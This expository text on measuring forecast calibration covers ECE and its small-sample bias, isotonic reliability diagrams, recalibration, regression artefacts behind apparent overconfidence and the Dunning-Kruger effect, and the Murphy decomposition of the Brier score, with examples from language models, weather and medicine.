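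The "calibration slope" isn't a complete measure of calibration, despite its name. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, looked at 40 papers that reported it and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as one. The optimistic agent has a perfect slope, but its forecasts are wrong on every task type. Even a perfect slope and intercept together aren't enough. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the success rates are 30%, 30% and 90%. The regression gives exactly a = 0 and b = 1, and the overall bias is zero, but every forecast is off by 10 or 20 points, which only the full curve shows.

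### Expected calibration error

Papers on language models most often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap in the table, computed from bins. If bin k has nₖ of the n cases, a mean forecast f̄ₖ and an event share x̄ₖ, then:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |f̄ₖ − x̄ₖ|

The absolute value in the ECE removes the sign of each bin's error, so the ECE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. An evaluator can recover the direction by adding up the contributions from bins where forecasts were too high separately from those where they were too low. For the overconfident agent, these parts are 0.07 and 0.05. Their sum is the ECE and their difference is the overall bias, so reporting both parts gives readers more information without losing the ECE.

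ECE also depends on the bins. With a single bin, it is the size of the overall bias. The agent that swapped its two answers, giving 0.4 before easier tasks and 0.8 before harder ones, would have an ECE of 0 with one bin and 0.4 with two. The effect is milder in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a multiple-choice exam differed by about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidence was mostly 90, 95 or 100, so a small change in a bin boundary could move many answers into a different bin.

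ECE is also too high in small samples. Chance puts the observed rate above the forecast in some bins and below it in others, and these gaps can't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. On 100 tasks, the perfectly calibrated example agent would have an average ECE of about 0.05. If an evaluator split the tasks into ten bins of ten, the average would be about 0.11, which many readers would take for a serious problem.

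*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins each time. The measured error was consistently large. The inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because real miscalibration gives most gaps a definite sign, so chance adds less. This probably explains why *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found only a small change for a poorly calibrated language model, whose average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500.

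The inflation matters when people use ECE to compare methods. Roelofs and colleagues took ten image classifiers and asked which of three corrections would calibrate each one best. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the right correction for only three of the ten, while choosing by their alternative measure gave it for seven. The alternative puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and uses the most bins for which the event share still rises from each bin to the next. Another remedy is to estimate how much chance adds to the ECE and subtract it.

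*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration error without bins. The method learns a correction to the forecasts on part of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest. Because a correction learned from limited data will be imperfect, the method underestimates the calibration error on average. A clearly positive result is therefore better evidence of miscalibration than an ordinary ECE of the same size.

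### Isotonic reliability diagrams

Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data. Their diagrams use isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event doesn't become less frequent as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best-fitting curve of this kind. It sorts the cases by forecast, starts with each outcome as its own group, and merges neighboring groups whenever the one with higher forecasts has the lower average outcome. It stops when no such pair remains.

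| Step | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merger | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final curve | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the success at 0.3 comes before a failure at 0.4, so the algorithm merges them into a group with an average of 1/2. The failure at 0.6 counts as 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the group and the average drops to 1/3. Nothing else is out of order. The three bins are the flat parts of the final curve. The diagram plots the height of each flat part, which is the average of x̄(f) over that part, against the original forecasts.

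For the Niamey rain forecasts, this method showed that a leading weather model, the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, was clearly miscalibrated. When the ensemble forecast a 17% to 38% chance of rain, the isotonic estimate of that chance was 12.5%. When it forecast 40% to 81%, the estimate was 48%, so in this sample a forecast of 80% was no stronger a sign of rain than one of 40%.

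With 86 days, some of this could be luck. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate many sets of outcomes in which the forecast probabilities are exactly right and record how far the curve strays from the diagonal. This gives a band around the diagonal, and a curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. The simulation treats cases as independent, which is doubtful for consecutive days in a rainy season or tasks from the same piece of software. If they are not independent, the true band may be wider.

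Like an ordinary reliability diagram, the isotonic diagram can show both optimism and overconfidence, but it can't show a success rate that falls as the forecast rises. For the agent that swapped its answers, the success rate drops from 80% at a forecast of 0.4 to 40% at 0.8. The algorithm merges all the forecasts into one group and draws a flat line at 0.6. An evaluator would see that the forecasts were useless for ranking tasks, but would miss that reversing them would make them useful.

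### Recalibration

If forecasts are consistently wrong in the same way, somebody can correct them before use. Platt scaling fits a and b in the logistic regression above to past forecasts and outcomes, then applies the same equation to new forecasts:

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(f / (1 − f))))

For the overconfident agent, a = 0 and b = 0.5, so 0.94 becomes 0.80 and 0.31 becomes 0.40. Isotonic recalibration replaces each forecast with the height of the isotonic curve at that point. It can fix any rising curve, including the one with success rates of 30%, 30% and 90%, which Platt scaling would leave unchanged. But it needs more data than Platt scaling. Fitted to the six tasks in the table, it would raise a forecast of 0.7 to 1 because of a single success.

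The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic recalibration may hardly matter with enough data. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared the two methods on 4,974 forecasting questions, using probabilities from outside the language model. The Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome) was 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic recalibration.

Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order of the forecasts, and isotonic recalibration can only create ties, so neither helps identify the tasks most likely to succeed. Both methods also need known outcomes, preferably from cases not used to judge the result. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic recalibration always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, so even random forecasts would have zero error on that data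 after recalibration.

It can be hard to keep the data used to fit a correction separate from the data used to test it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* fits its correction to all forecasts except the one being corrected. The fitting data can still include forecasts of the same question from other dates, and the paper warns that this may make its results too favourable.

Language models that forecast events have sometimes been too cautious, giving probabilities too close to 0.5. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, corrects this with Platt scaling, which moves low probabilities lower and high ones higher. It found that changing the prompt was largely ineffective. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tried a fixed correction of this type on a system using GPT-5.1. The correction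 multiplied the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.8 into 0.92, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A correction for hedging helps only when the forecasts are hedged, so it has to be estimated again for each new model and set of questions.

### What a calibration check can miss

An agent that always forecasts the base rate, like the one that always forecasts 0.6, is calibrated but can't rank cases. On the balanced set of biological hypotheses, a constant 0.5 even had a better Brier score (0.25) than Claude Opus 5 (0.277) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.288). But given a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, either model would give the true one the higher probability about three times in four. Pohle (2020) argues in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that calibration checks alone are incomplete because they don't measure how much information forecasts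 contain (their resolution).

Opposite errors can also cancel within a forecast level. Suppose that the 50 tasks forecast at 0.4 consist of 25 in Python, of which 15 succeed, and 25 in Rust, of which 5 succeed. The overall success rate is 40%, so the point is on the diagonal, but the agent is 20 points too pessimistic about Python and 20 points too optimistic about Rust. Grouping by language is legitimate because the agent knew the language of each task. Someone who delegates only Rust tasks and relies on the 0.4 forecast would expect twice as many successes as they get.

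Even when errors don't cancel out, an average can hide large differences. Claude Opus 5's calibration error on the hypotheses averaged 0.24 but ranged from 0.08 for genetic associations to 0.33 for the effects of drugs on cancer cells. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) criticises ordinary Platt scaling for assuming the same error throughout a task, and fits separate corrections to clusters of similar cases.

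Smaller groups give noisier estimates, and an evaluator who checks 20 groups should expect about one to be off by at least two standard errors by chance alone. To reduce this noise, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* blends each group's correction with the overall one. The group's own correction gets a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of known outcomes in the group, so it counts for half when n is 50.

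Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high (an intercept of −1.04) and too extreme (a slope of 0.63). Refitting the model to the local patients improved its calibration. Dawid points out, however, that a forecaster who achieves a satisfactory overall calibration curve by recalibrating may still be poorly calibrated on other permissible selections of cases.

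There is some evidence in the other direction. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three biological domains and tested it on the third. Its calibration largely carried over, although much of its ability to rank hypotheses did not. However, half of the hypotheses in every domain were true by design, so a model that had learned to keep its average forecast near 0.5 would have had the right average in the new domain too. In practice, the share of true hypotheses rarely stays the same when the setting changes.

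More training data doesn't remove the need to check calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a small classifier on increasing amounts of data. Its expected calibration error was lowest, at 4.1%, with 20% of the data. Its overall bias was higher with all the data (+6.6 points) than with 5% of it (+4.8 points). The paper recommends checking calibration on held-out cases from the setting where people will use the model.

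## Noisy judgement and self-ratings grouped by performance

Grouping by forecast can also mislead. People and language models may round, guess or give a different number the next time, even when their judgement hasn't changed. This random error makes forecasts look overconfident when they are grouped by forecast, even if they are right on average.

This objection comes from psychology, where two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions about human judgement. In one, researchers started from the objective probability of an event and found that the probabilities people stated for it were generally too cautious. In the other, researchers started from the stated probabilities, counted how often people were right, and found that people generally seemed overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and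 showed that the same data can produce both results, depending on the direction of the analysis. They reproduced this with a model in which people form a true judgement and then report it with random error.

### A forecaster with random error

Suppose half of all events have a true chance of 0.3 and the rest have a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster knows each event's true chance but randomly adds or subtracts 0.2 when reporting it.

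| True chance | Random error | Report | Share of cases | Share that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 25% | 70% |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 25% | 70% |

The errors cancel at each true chance, so the reports average the correct 0.3 and 0.7. But events forecast at 0.9 happen only 70% of the time, and events forecast at 0.1 happen 30% of the time. The forecaster has no tendency to exaggerate. The reports of 0.9 are the cases where the error happened to be upward, so this is regression to the mean again, now when grouping by forecast.

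With larger errors, the same forecaster can look too cautious as well. If the random error is 0.4 in either direction and reports must stay between 0 and 1, a true chance of 0.7 leads to a report of 1 or 0.3, which average 0.65. A true chance of 0.3 leads to 0 or 0.7, which average 0.35. The reports are slightly too close to the middle when grouped by true chance, because the limits at 0 and 1 cut off some of the errors. But they are far too extreme when grouped by report, since events that the forecaster calls certain happen only 70% of the time.

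Grouping by outcome doesn't detect the noise. In the original example, the reports average 0.58 for events that happen and 0.42 for events that don't. A forecaster who reported the true chance of every event would have the same averages, because the random errors cancel within each group.

### Face value and tilt

Grouping by forecast shows whether a user can take a stated probability at face value, and the noisy forecaster's probabilities fail this test. Someone who bets as if 0.9 meant 90% will lose money, whatever the cause of the error. The noisy reports have a Brier score of 0.25, no better than saying 0.5 every time. Recalibration would lower the score to 0.23 by replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3, and it doesn't require knowing the true chances.

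A separate question is whether the underlying judgement is biased, meaning that it would still be too high, too low or too extreme without the random error. You would answer it by comparing the average report with the true chance. The distinction matters for improving the forecaster. Averaging the noisy forecaster's answers to the same question over many attempts would recover 0.3 or 0.7 if the errors were independent, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias.

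Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, rejected the idea that the same data can show both overconfidence and underconfidence. Mean confidence minus overall accuracy doesn't depend on how the data are grouped. If the diagnosis changes with the grouping, they argued, the measure is unsuitable, as the slope of a fitted line is. They also defended taking probabilities at face value. If a lawyer tells a client that the chance of winning is 99%, the client has good reason to be upset on learning that the lawyer is right only 75% of the time when this confident.

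Their measure gives the noisy forecaster an overall bias of zero, since its reports average 0.5 and half of the events happen. But many of these experiments measure confidence in a chosen answer, on a scale from 50% to 100%, and there the noise creates a bias. Suppose the forecaster answers "yes" when its report is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below, and guesses at 0.5. Half of its answers then have a confidence of 90% and are right 70% of the time. The other half have a confidence of 50% and are right 50% of the time. Mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the forecaster is overconfident by 10 points even though its errors average zero. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, where students predicted how other students had answered a personality questionnaire, mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. Noise could have produced much of that gap, although this example doesn't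 show that it did.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom had helped raise the objection, developed a test of how much of the overconfidence random error could explain. They compared people's judgements with the predictions of a model that added random error to perfectly calibrated judgement, and found clear overconfidence beyond what the model predicted. Some of the disagreement was also about what "overconfidence" meant. Harvey (1997) observed that people who called it a regression effect seemed to use the word quite differently from the psychologists who first set out to explain it.

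### When the true chance is known

Most events happen or fail to happen once, and a single outcome doesn't reveal its probability. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call the idea of a "true" probability controversial and avoid it. Calibration doesn't require a true probability, because it relates forecasts directly to outcomes. They also find it hard to believe that forecasters all see the same true probability and add independent errors, as if everyone were applying one procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. In their model, forecasters differ because they have, or choose to use, different information.

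Their view weakens the case for grouping by true chance. A forecaster who can't tell events with a 0.3 chance from those with a 0.7 chance, and says 0.5 for all of them, can be calibrated but will look 20 points too low whenever the true chance is 0.7. As with grouping by outcome, the groups depend on information the forecaster didn't have. Grouping by true chance can reveal a tilt only if the forecaster could have known that chance.

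Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test comes close to meeting this condition. A language model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and predicts the age at death. It then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability for that prediction. For the 1-year range, the 11 models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they gave 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%.

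These gaps are real miscalibration. Grouping by the range is legitimate because the question provides it, and luck doesn't affect the comparison because it uses probabilities instead of individual deaths. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues measured its strength by regressing each model's overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older model whose confidence averaged about 80%, but only 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the other six, so the method doesn't inevitably produce the effect.

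Researchers can also test for bias without knowing the true probabilities, by changing something that shouldn't affect them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares a model's confidence in its own answers and in identical answers that appear to come from a user. Across six models, confidence was up to 26% higher for the models' own answers. Identical answers are equally likely to be right, so the two levels of confidence can't both be correct. Overconfidence fell when the model's answer was presented as the user's, which suggests that the higher level was less accurate.

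### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A person's estimate of their own test score is a kind of forecast, and psychologists have often grouped these estimates by the actual score. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning did this with Cornell University students, whom they tested on humour, logical reasoning and grammar. On the reasoning test, the bottom quarter of students scored around the 12th percentile (ahead of 12% of their peers) but on average placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underestimated themselves, though by less. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skills as producing one, so people who lack those skills perform badly and can't tell that they have. The pattern became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

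Even calibrated self-estimates look biased when grouped by actual score, as other numerical forecasts do. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and people's predictions of their own scores are calibrated and explain 25% of the variance. The bottom quarter of scores averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, or 37.3. This group's predictions are on average only a quarter as far below 50, at 46.8.

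| Group | Mean score | Mean prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter by score | 37.3 | 46.8 | +9.5 |
| Top quarter by score | 62.7 | 53.2 | −9.5 |
| Bottom quarter by prediction | 43.6 | 43.6 | 0 |
| Top quarter by prediction | 56.4 | 56.4 | 0 |

The errors in this example are symmetrical, but in Kruger and Dunning's data the bottom quarter overestimated themselves by more than the top quarter underestimated themselves. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) explained this asymmetry by combining regression with people's general tendency to think they are better than average. If everyone in the example added 5 points to their prediction, the bottom quarter would be 14.5 points too high and the top quarter only 4.5 too low. In Krueger and Mueller's replication, the asymmetry disappeared when they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average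 effect. They found no evidence that any of several other variables they tested explained the link between low scores and overestimation.

General optimism is still a real bias, and the 1999 figures are good evidence of it. The average percentile in a group has to be about 50, so calibrated people with no idea of their ability would all say 50. Regression alone could therefore raise the bottom quarter's average estimate from 12 to 50, but not to 68. The dispute is over whether unskilled people also have a special problem with self-knowledge. A researcher writing in Scientific American thinks not, and reports that nearly 80% of the unskilled students in the team's data estimated their ability fairly well.

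*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) reviews several later critiques that used simulations and regressions. In one, Ackerman and colleagues produced the familiar graph from two simulated random variables with a correlation of 0.19. In another, Gignac and Zajenkowski used data from the general public to check whether self-estimates were more scattered at some levels of ability than at others, and whether the relationship between estimated and actual ability was curved. They found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had.

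Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through a statistics exam, to predict their grade, and offered a bonus point for coming within 3 points. They explain the Dunning-Kruger effect by the limits of the grading scale. A student who usually scores 95 has little room to guess too high and a lot of room to guess too low. Their model treats each prediction as the actual grade plus random error, kept between 0 and 100, and they conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact.

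This demonstration is weaker than the "near-perfect" fit suggests. The random error estimated from the individual predictions had a standard deviation of about 12.7 points. The average grade was 39.8, so for a typical student the limits were more than three standard deviations away and hardly mattered. Matching the observed curve closely required a standard deviation of 29.6, more than double the actual spread of the prediction errors, which was 13.0. Ordinary regression to the mean more plausibly explains most of the pattern. These students were also slightly pessimistic overall, predicting 38.6 on average, so the better-than-average effect isn't universal.

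### Does a real effect remain?

Defenders of the original account have answered the regression argument with further experiments. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of Kruger and Dunning's 1999 studies and later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues as evidence against the argument. In the usual analysis, the researcher uses a person's score to assign them to a group, then subtracts the same score from their self-estimate. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". Bad luck on the test can put someone in the bottom group and also make their self-estimate look too high. Using a separate score for each step is one way to settle part of the dispute.

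McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ranked 151 current and former university students on 48 visual reasoning puzzles, then measured performance and estimation errors on 90 others, so that the same scores were not used for both steps. Less skilled participants still tended to overestimate themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.53 when people estimated their rank and −0.42 when they estimated their score.

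The participants also rated their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles, which allowed a test of Kruger and Dunning's explanation. People who did badly were less confident than people who did well. Their ratings also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, but no worse than expected given how little they knew about the puzzles. In a statistical model linking these measures, differences in performance accounted for the whole pattern, and differences in self-monitoring had a weak effect in the opposite direction. The less skilled did overestimate themselves more, but apparently not because they were worse at judging their own answers.

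The pattern isn't evidence of bias even after the correction for double dipping. In McIntosh and colleagues' study, scores on the two sets of puzzles correlated at 0.73. Suppose the calibrated people in the example took two tests with this correlation, and their predictions for the second test were related to their first score only through their skill. The bottom quarter on the first test would average 40.7 on the second but predict 46.8, still overestimating themselves by 6.1 points, instead of 9.5. Using separate tests removes the part of the error that comes from luck, but people who don't know exactly how skilled they are will still make predictions that are too close to the average.

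Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, applied the same correction to the hard-easy effect in tests of general knowledge. In their example of how luck can produce the effect, everyone is right 75% of the time and has 75% confidence, but by chance some groups of answers turn out 80% right and others 70%. Confidence then looks 5 points too low in the first groups and 5 points too high in the others, so accuracy and overconfidence correlate at −1 even though there is no real hard-easy effect.

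In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy was −0.63. Measuring accuracy and overconfidence on separate sets of questions flattened the slope to −0.42. Also correcting for random error near the ends of the confidence scale flattened it to −0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27, which is consistent with no hard-easy effect but also with a slope of about −0.47. They also found that, across the wider literature, people were overconfident by 9 points on average when researchers had picked the questions, but by only 1 point when the questions were a random sample from a defined subject, such as all German cities above a certain size.

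### Code models and the Dunning-Kruger effect

In *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect in language models. They gave nine models 40 questions each and counted confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones. Google's PaLM gave three correct answers with a confidence score below 5, which they took as a possible sign of underestimation. But PaLM also gave five wrong answers with scores below 5, so three of its eight low-confidence answers were right, which is reasonable. GPT-4 gave all 40 of its answers a score above 7, but only 25 were right. This is better evidence of miscalibration because it groups answers by stated confidence.

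A larger study, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), tested six models, ranging from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Each model answered the questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured "relative confidence" by showing a model pairs of questions and asking which one it was more confident of answering. They used a rating system like the one in chess to turn these choices into a score for each question. The paper concludes that weaker models overestimate themselves more, and that models in general do so more in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon.

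The analysis does group by realized performance. It sorts the models and the languages by accuracy, then subtracts the same accuracy from confidence to get overconfidence. How much this matters depends on the number of questions. Let ρ be the reliability of the accuracy scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between languages and not from the luck of which questions were in the test. If overconfidence is regressed on measured accuracy, then:

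observed slope = ρ × true slope − (1 − ρ)

The last term is the artefact. Most of the languages had 1,000 questions, so the standard error of their accuracy was at most 1.6 points. If real accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, the artefact would add only about −0.02 to the slope. If every language had only 90 questions, as Ceylon did, it would add about −0.22. Luck can't explain a large gap for COBOL, which had 1,000 questions, but it could noticeably distort the results for several of the rare languages.

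Relative confidence has a more serious problem, because the researchers rescaled it so that each model's least confident question gets 0 and its most confident gets 1. This removes any information about the model's overall confidence. A model that gets 30% of the questions right and one that gets 90% right could have the same average relative confidence. Subtracting accuracy would then make the weaker model look overconfident and the stronger one underconfident, even if both were calibrated. The researchers interpret a pattern like this as a sign that better models may become underconfident.

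The correlations in the paper don't support its conclusion either. It reports a rank correlation of 0.775 between accuracy and "overestimation", but it defines overestimation there as stated confidence minus relative confidence, which doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. The correlation is also positive, so this gap is larger for the better performers, as the paper states. The paper reports identical results for models and for languages, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. That p-value fits 37 languages, but a correlation of 0.775 across six models would have a p-value of roughly 0.07.

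In another version of the experiment, the researchers sampled several sets of answers from the same model and treated each set as a separate participant. They report that the effect was strongest in this version. But these participants all have the same underlying ability, so sorting them by score mostly sorts them by luck. With ρ near zero, the formula gives a slope of about −1 for ordinary overconfidence whether or not the model is biased, so a pattern in these data would be less informative than one in the other versions.

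The paper acknowledges that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be purely statistical, but leaves the question open. To answer much of it with the existing data, the researchers could split each language's questions at random, rank the languages by accuracy on one half, and compute stated confidence minus accuracy on the other. If overconfidence still fell as accuracy rose, luck in the scores would not be the cause. This result would also be more informative than the same result in people, who may not know how skilled they are. A model can see which language a question is about, so consistently excessive confidence in COBOL would be real miscalibration. The paper also compares the models' confidence with public rankings of how widely programmers use each language. This comparison is useful because the rankings don't depend on the models' scores, but the paper reports a correlation with confidence,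 not with confidence minus accuracy.

The split would not show that weaker models are worse at judging their own answers, which Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. If every model stated a confidence of about 0.8, the weaker ones would be more overconfident simply because they were wrong more often. Testing Kruger and Dunning's explanation would require many more than six models and a measure of how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, adjusted for accuracy as in McIntosh and colleagues' study.

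## The Murphy decomposition and its outcome-based counterpart

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, is the same however an evaluator groups the cases. For the example agent's 100 tasks, it is:

0.40 × 0.2² + 0.10 × 0.8² + 0.20 × 0.6² + 0.30 × 0.4² = 0.20

This number splits into different components depending on whether we group the cases by forecast or by outcome. Each set of components includes a term that looks like a measure of bias. For this calibrated agent, that term is zero when we group by forecast and 0.167 when we group by outcome.

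### Splitting the score by forecast

Among all cases with the same forecast f, the event happened in a share x̄(f). The average squared error across these cases is the squared distance from f to x̄(f) plus the variance of the outcomes around x̄(f).

average of (f − x)² = (f − x̄(f))² + x̄(f)(1 − x̄(f))

For the tasks forecast at 0.8, this gives 0 + 0.16, and for those forecast at 0.4, it gives 0 + 0.24. Averaging over all the cases gives:

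Brier score = E[(f − x̄(f))²] + E[x̄(f)(1 − x̄(f))]

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published this two-part version in 1963, according to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a review of ways to split the score. Allan Murphy took it a step further in 1973. The total variance of the outcomes is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It equals the variance within the forecast groups plus the variance between them, so the last term above is b(1 − b) minus the variance between groups:

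Brier score = E[(f − x̄(f))²] − Var(x̄(f)) + b(1 − b)

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

In the example, the success rates are 20 points above and below the overall rate of 60%, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. Meteorologists usually call the miscalibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.

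The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate. It equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, so it is the score to beat on a given set of cases. Yates imagines two doctors who diagnose different groups of patients. Doctor A has a Brier score of 0.13 and doctor B a worse 0.23. But 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's, so the uncertainty is 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. Doctor A would have scored better by giving every patient a 10% chance, while B beat the base rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict whether a language model will succeed at a task, warns of the same problem when comparing Brier scores across models with different success rates.

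Real forecasts can have the same Brier score but very different skill. In *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, Foulley (2021) tested a simple statistical model on 384 Champions League matches. The model's Brier score was about 0.185 for both home wins and draws. The uncertainty term was 0.246 for home wins, so the model improved on the base rate by 25%. For draws, which are less common, the uncertainty term was 0.188 and the improvement was only 1%.

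The decomposition also explains how Claude Opus 5 could rank biological hypotheses fairly well and still score worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The uncertainty was 0.25 and the model's score was 0.277, so its miscalibration exceeded its resolution by 0.027.

### Splitting the score by outcome

Murphy and Winkler also gave a counterpart that starts from the outcome. The derivation has the same steps with forecasts and outcomes swapped. Let f̄₁ be the mean forecast on successes and f̄₀ the mean forecast on failures. Within each outcome group, the average squared error is the variance of the forecasts plus the squared distance from their mean to the outcome:

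Brier score = E[Var(f | x)] + b(1 − f̄₁)² + (1 − b)f̄₀²

The variance within the two groups is the total variance of the forecasts minus the variance between the group means, which is b(1 − b)(f̄₁ − f̄₀)². Substituting this gives:

Brier score = Var(f) + [b(1 − f̄₁)² + (1 − b)f̄₀²] − b(1 − b)(f̄₁ − f̄₀)²

Brier score = forecast variance + type 2 conditional bias − discrimination

Foulley takes the name "type 2 conditional bias" from Bradley, Hashino and Schwartz (2003), *Distributions-oriented verification of probability forecasts for small data samples*. This bias combines the two errors from the earlier sections, the shortfall on successes and the excess on failures, by squaring them and averaging over all cases. In the example, these errors are 1/3 and 1/2, so the bias is 0.6 × (1/3)² + 0.4 × (1/2)² = 0.167. The forecast variance is 0.04 and the discrimination term is 0.24 × (1/6)² = 0.007.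 The total is 0.04 + 0.167 − 0.007 = 0.20, as before.

The table applies both decompositions to five agents on the same tasks. The uncertainty is 0.24 in every row.

| Agent (forecast on easier / harder tasks) | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Forecast variance | Type 2 bias | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (0.8 / 0.4) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.007 |
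| Constant (0.6 / 0.6) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Exaggerating (1 / 0) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| Reversed (0.4 / 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.007 |
| Perfect (1 before successes, 0 before failures) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.240 |

### Why only one of the bias terms should be zero

A forecaster can have zero miscalibration with any amount of information, as the constant agent does. Type 2 bias is zero only if the forecasts average 1 on successes and 0 on failures, which requires perfect prediction.

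For a calibrated forecaster, the Brier score equals E[f(1 − f)], the quantity in the earlier formulas for the shortfall and the excess. Putting those formulas into the type 2 term gives:

type 2 bias of a calibrated forecaster = (Brier score)² / (b(1 − b))

In the example, this is 0.2² / 0.24 = 0.167. A calibrated forecaster can therefore reduce its type 2 bias only by finding information that improves its score.

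An uncalibrated forecaster can also reduce type 2 bias by exaggerating, but this makes its forecasts less accurate, as described earlier. The exaggerating agent in the table rounds the calibrated agent's forecasts to 1 and 0. Its type 2 bias is slightly more than half the calibrated agent's, but its Brier score is 50% worse.

For home wins in Foulley's data, the type 2 bias was 0.144 and the miscalibration was about 0.003. A calibrated forecaster with the same Brier score and base rate would have a type 2 bias of 0.139, so nearly all of the observed type 2 bias would occur even with calibrated forecasts. The small miscalibration term still matters, since the model's forecasts of home wins were about 5 percentage points too high on average. This upward bias adds only 0.0024 to the score because the components use squared errors. A test of the calibration intercept gave evidence of the bias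 (p = 0.03), while a test based on the Brier score did not (p = 0.31).

Some forecasters reduce type 2 bias on purpose. *An enhanced meteorological ensemble postprocessing scheme* (Zhang, Ghazvinian and Seo, 2022) replaces the usual linear regression with one that also penalises type 2 bias, to stop statistical corrections from shrinking forecasts of heavy rain. Like the constraint that Lee and Chen added to their models, the penalty lowers accuracy somewhat over all cases, at least on the data used for fitting. This may be worthwhile for a user who cares mainly about floods.

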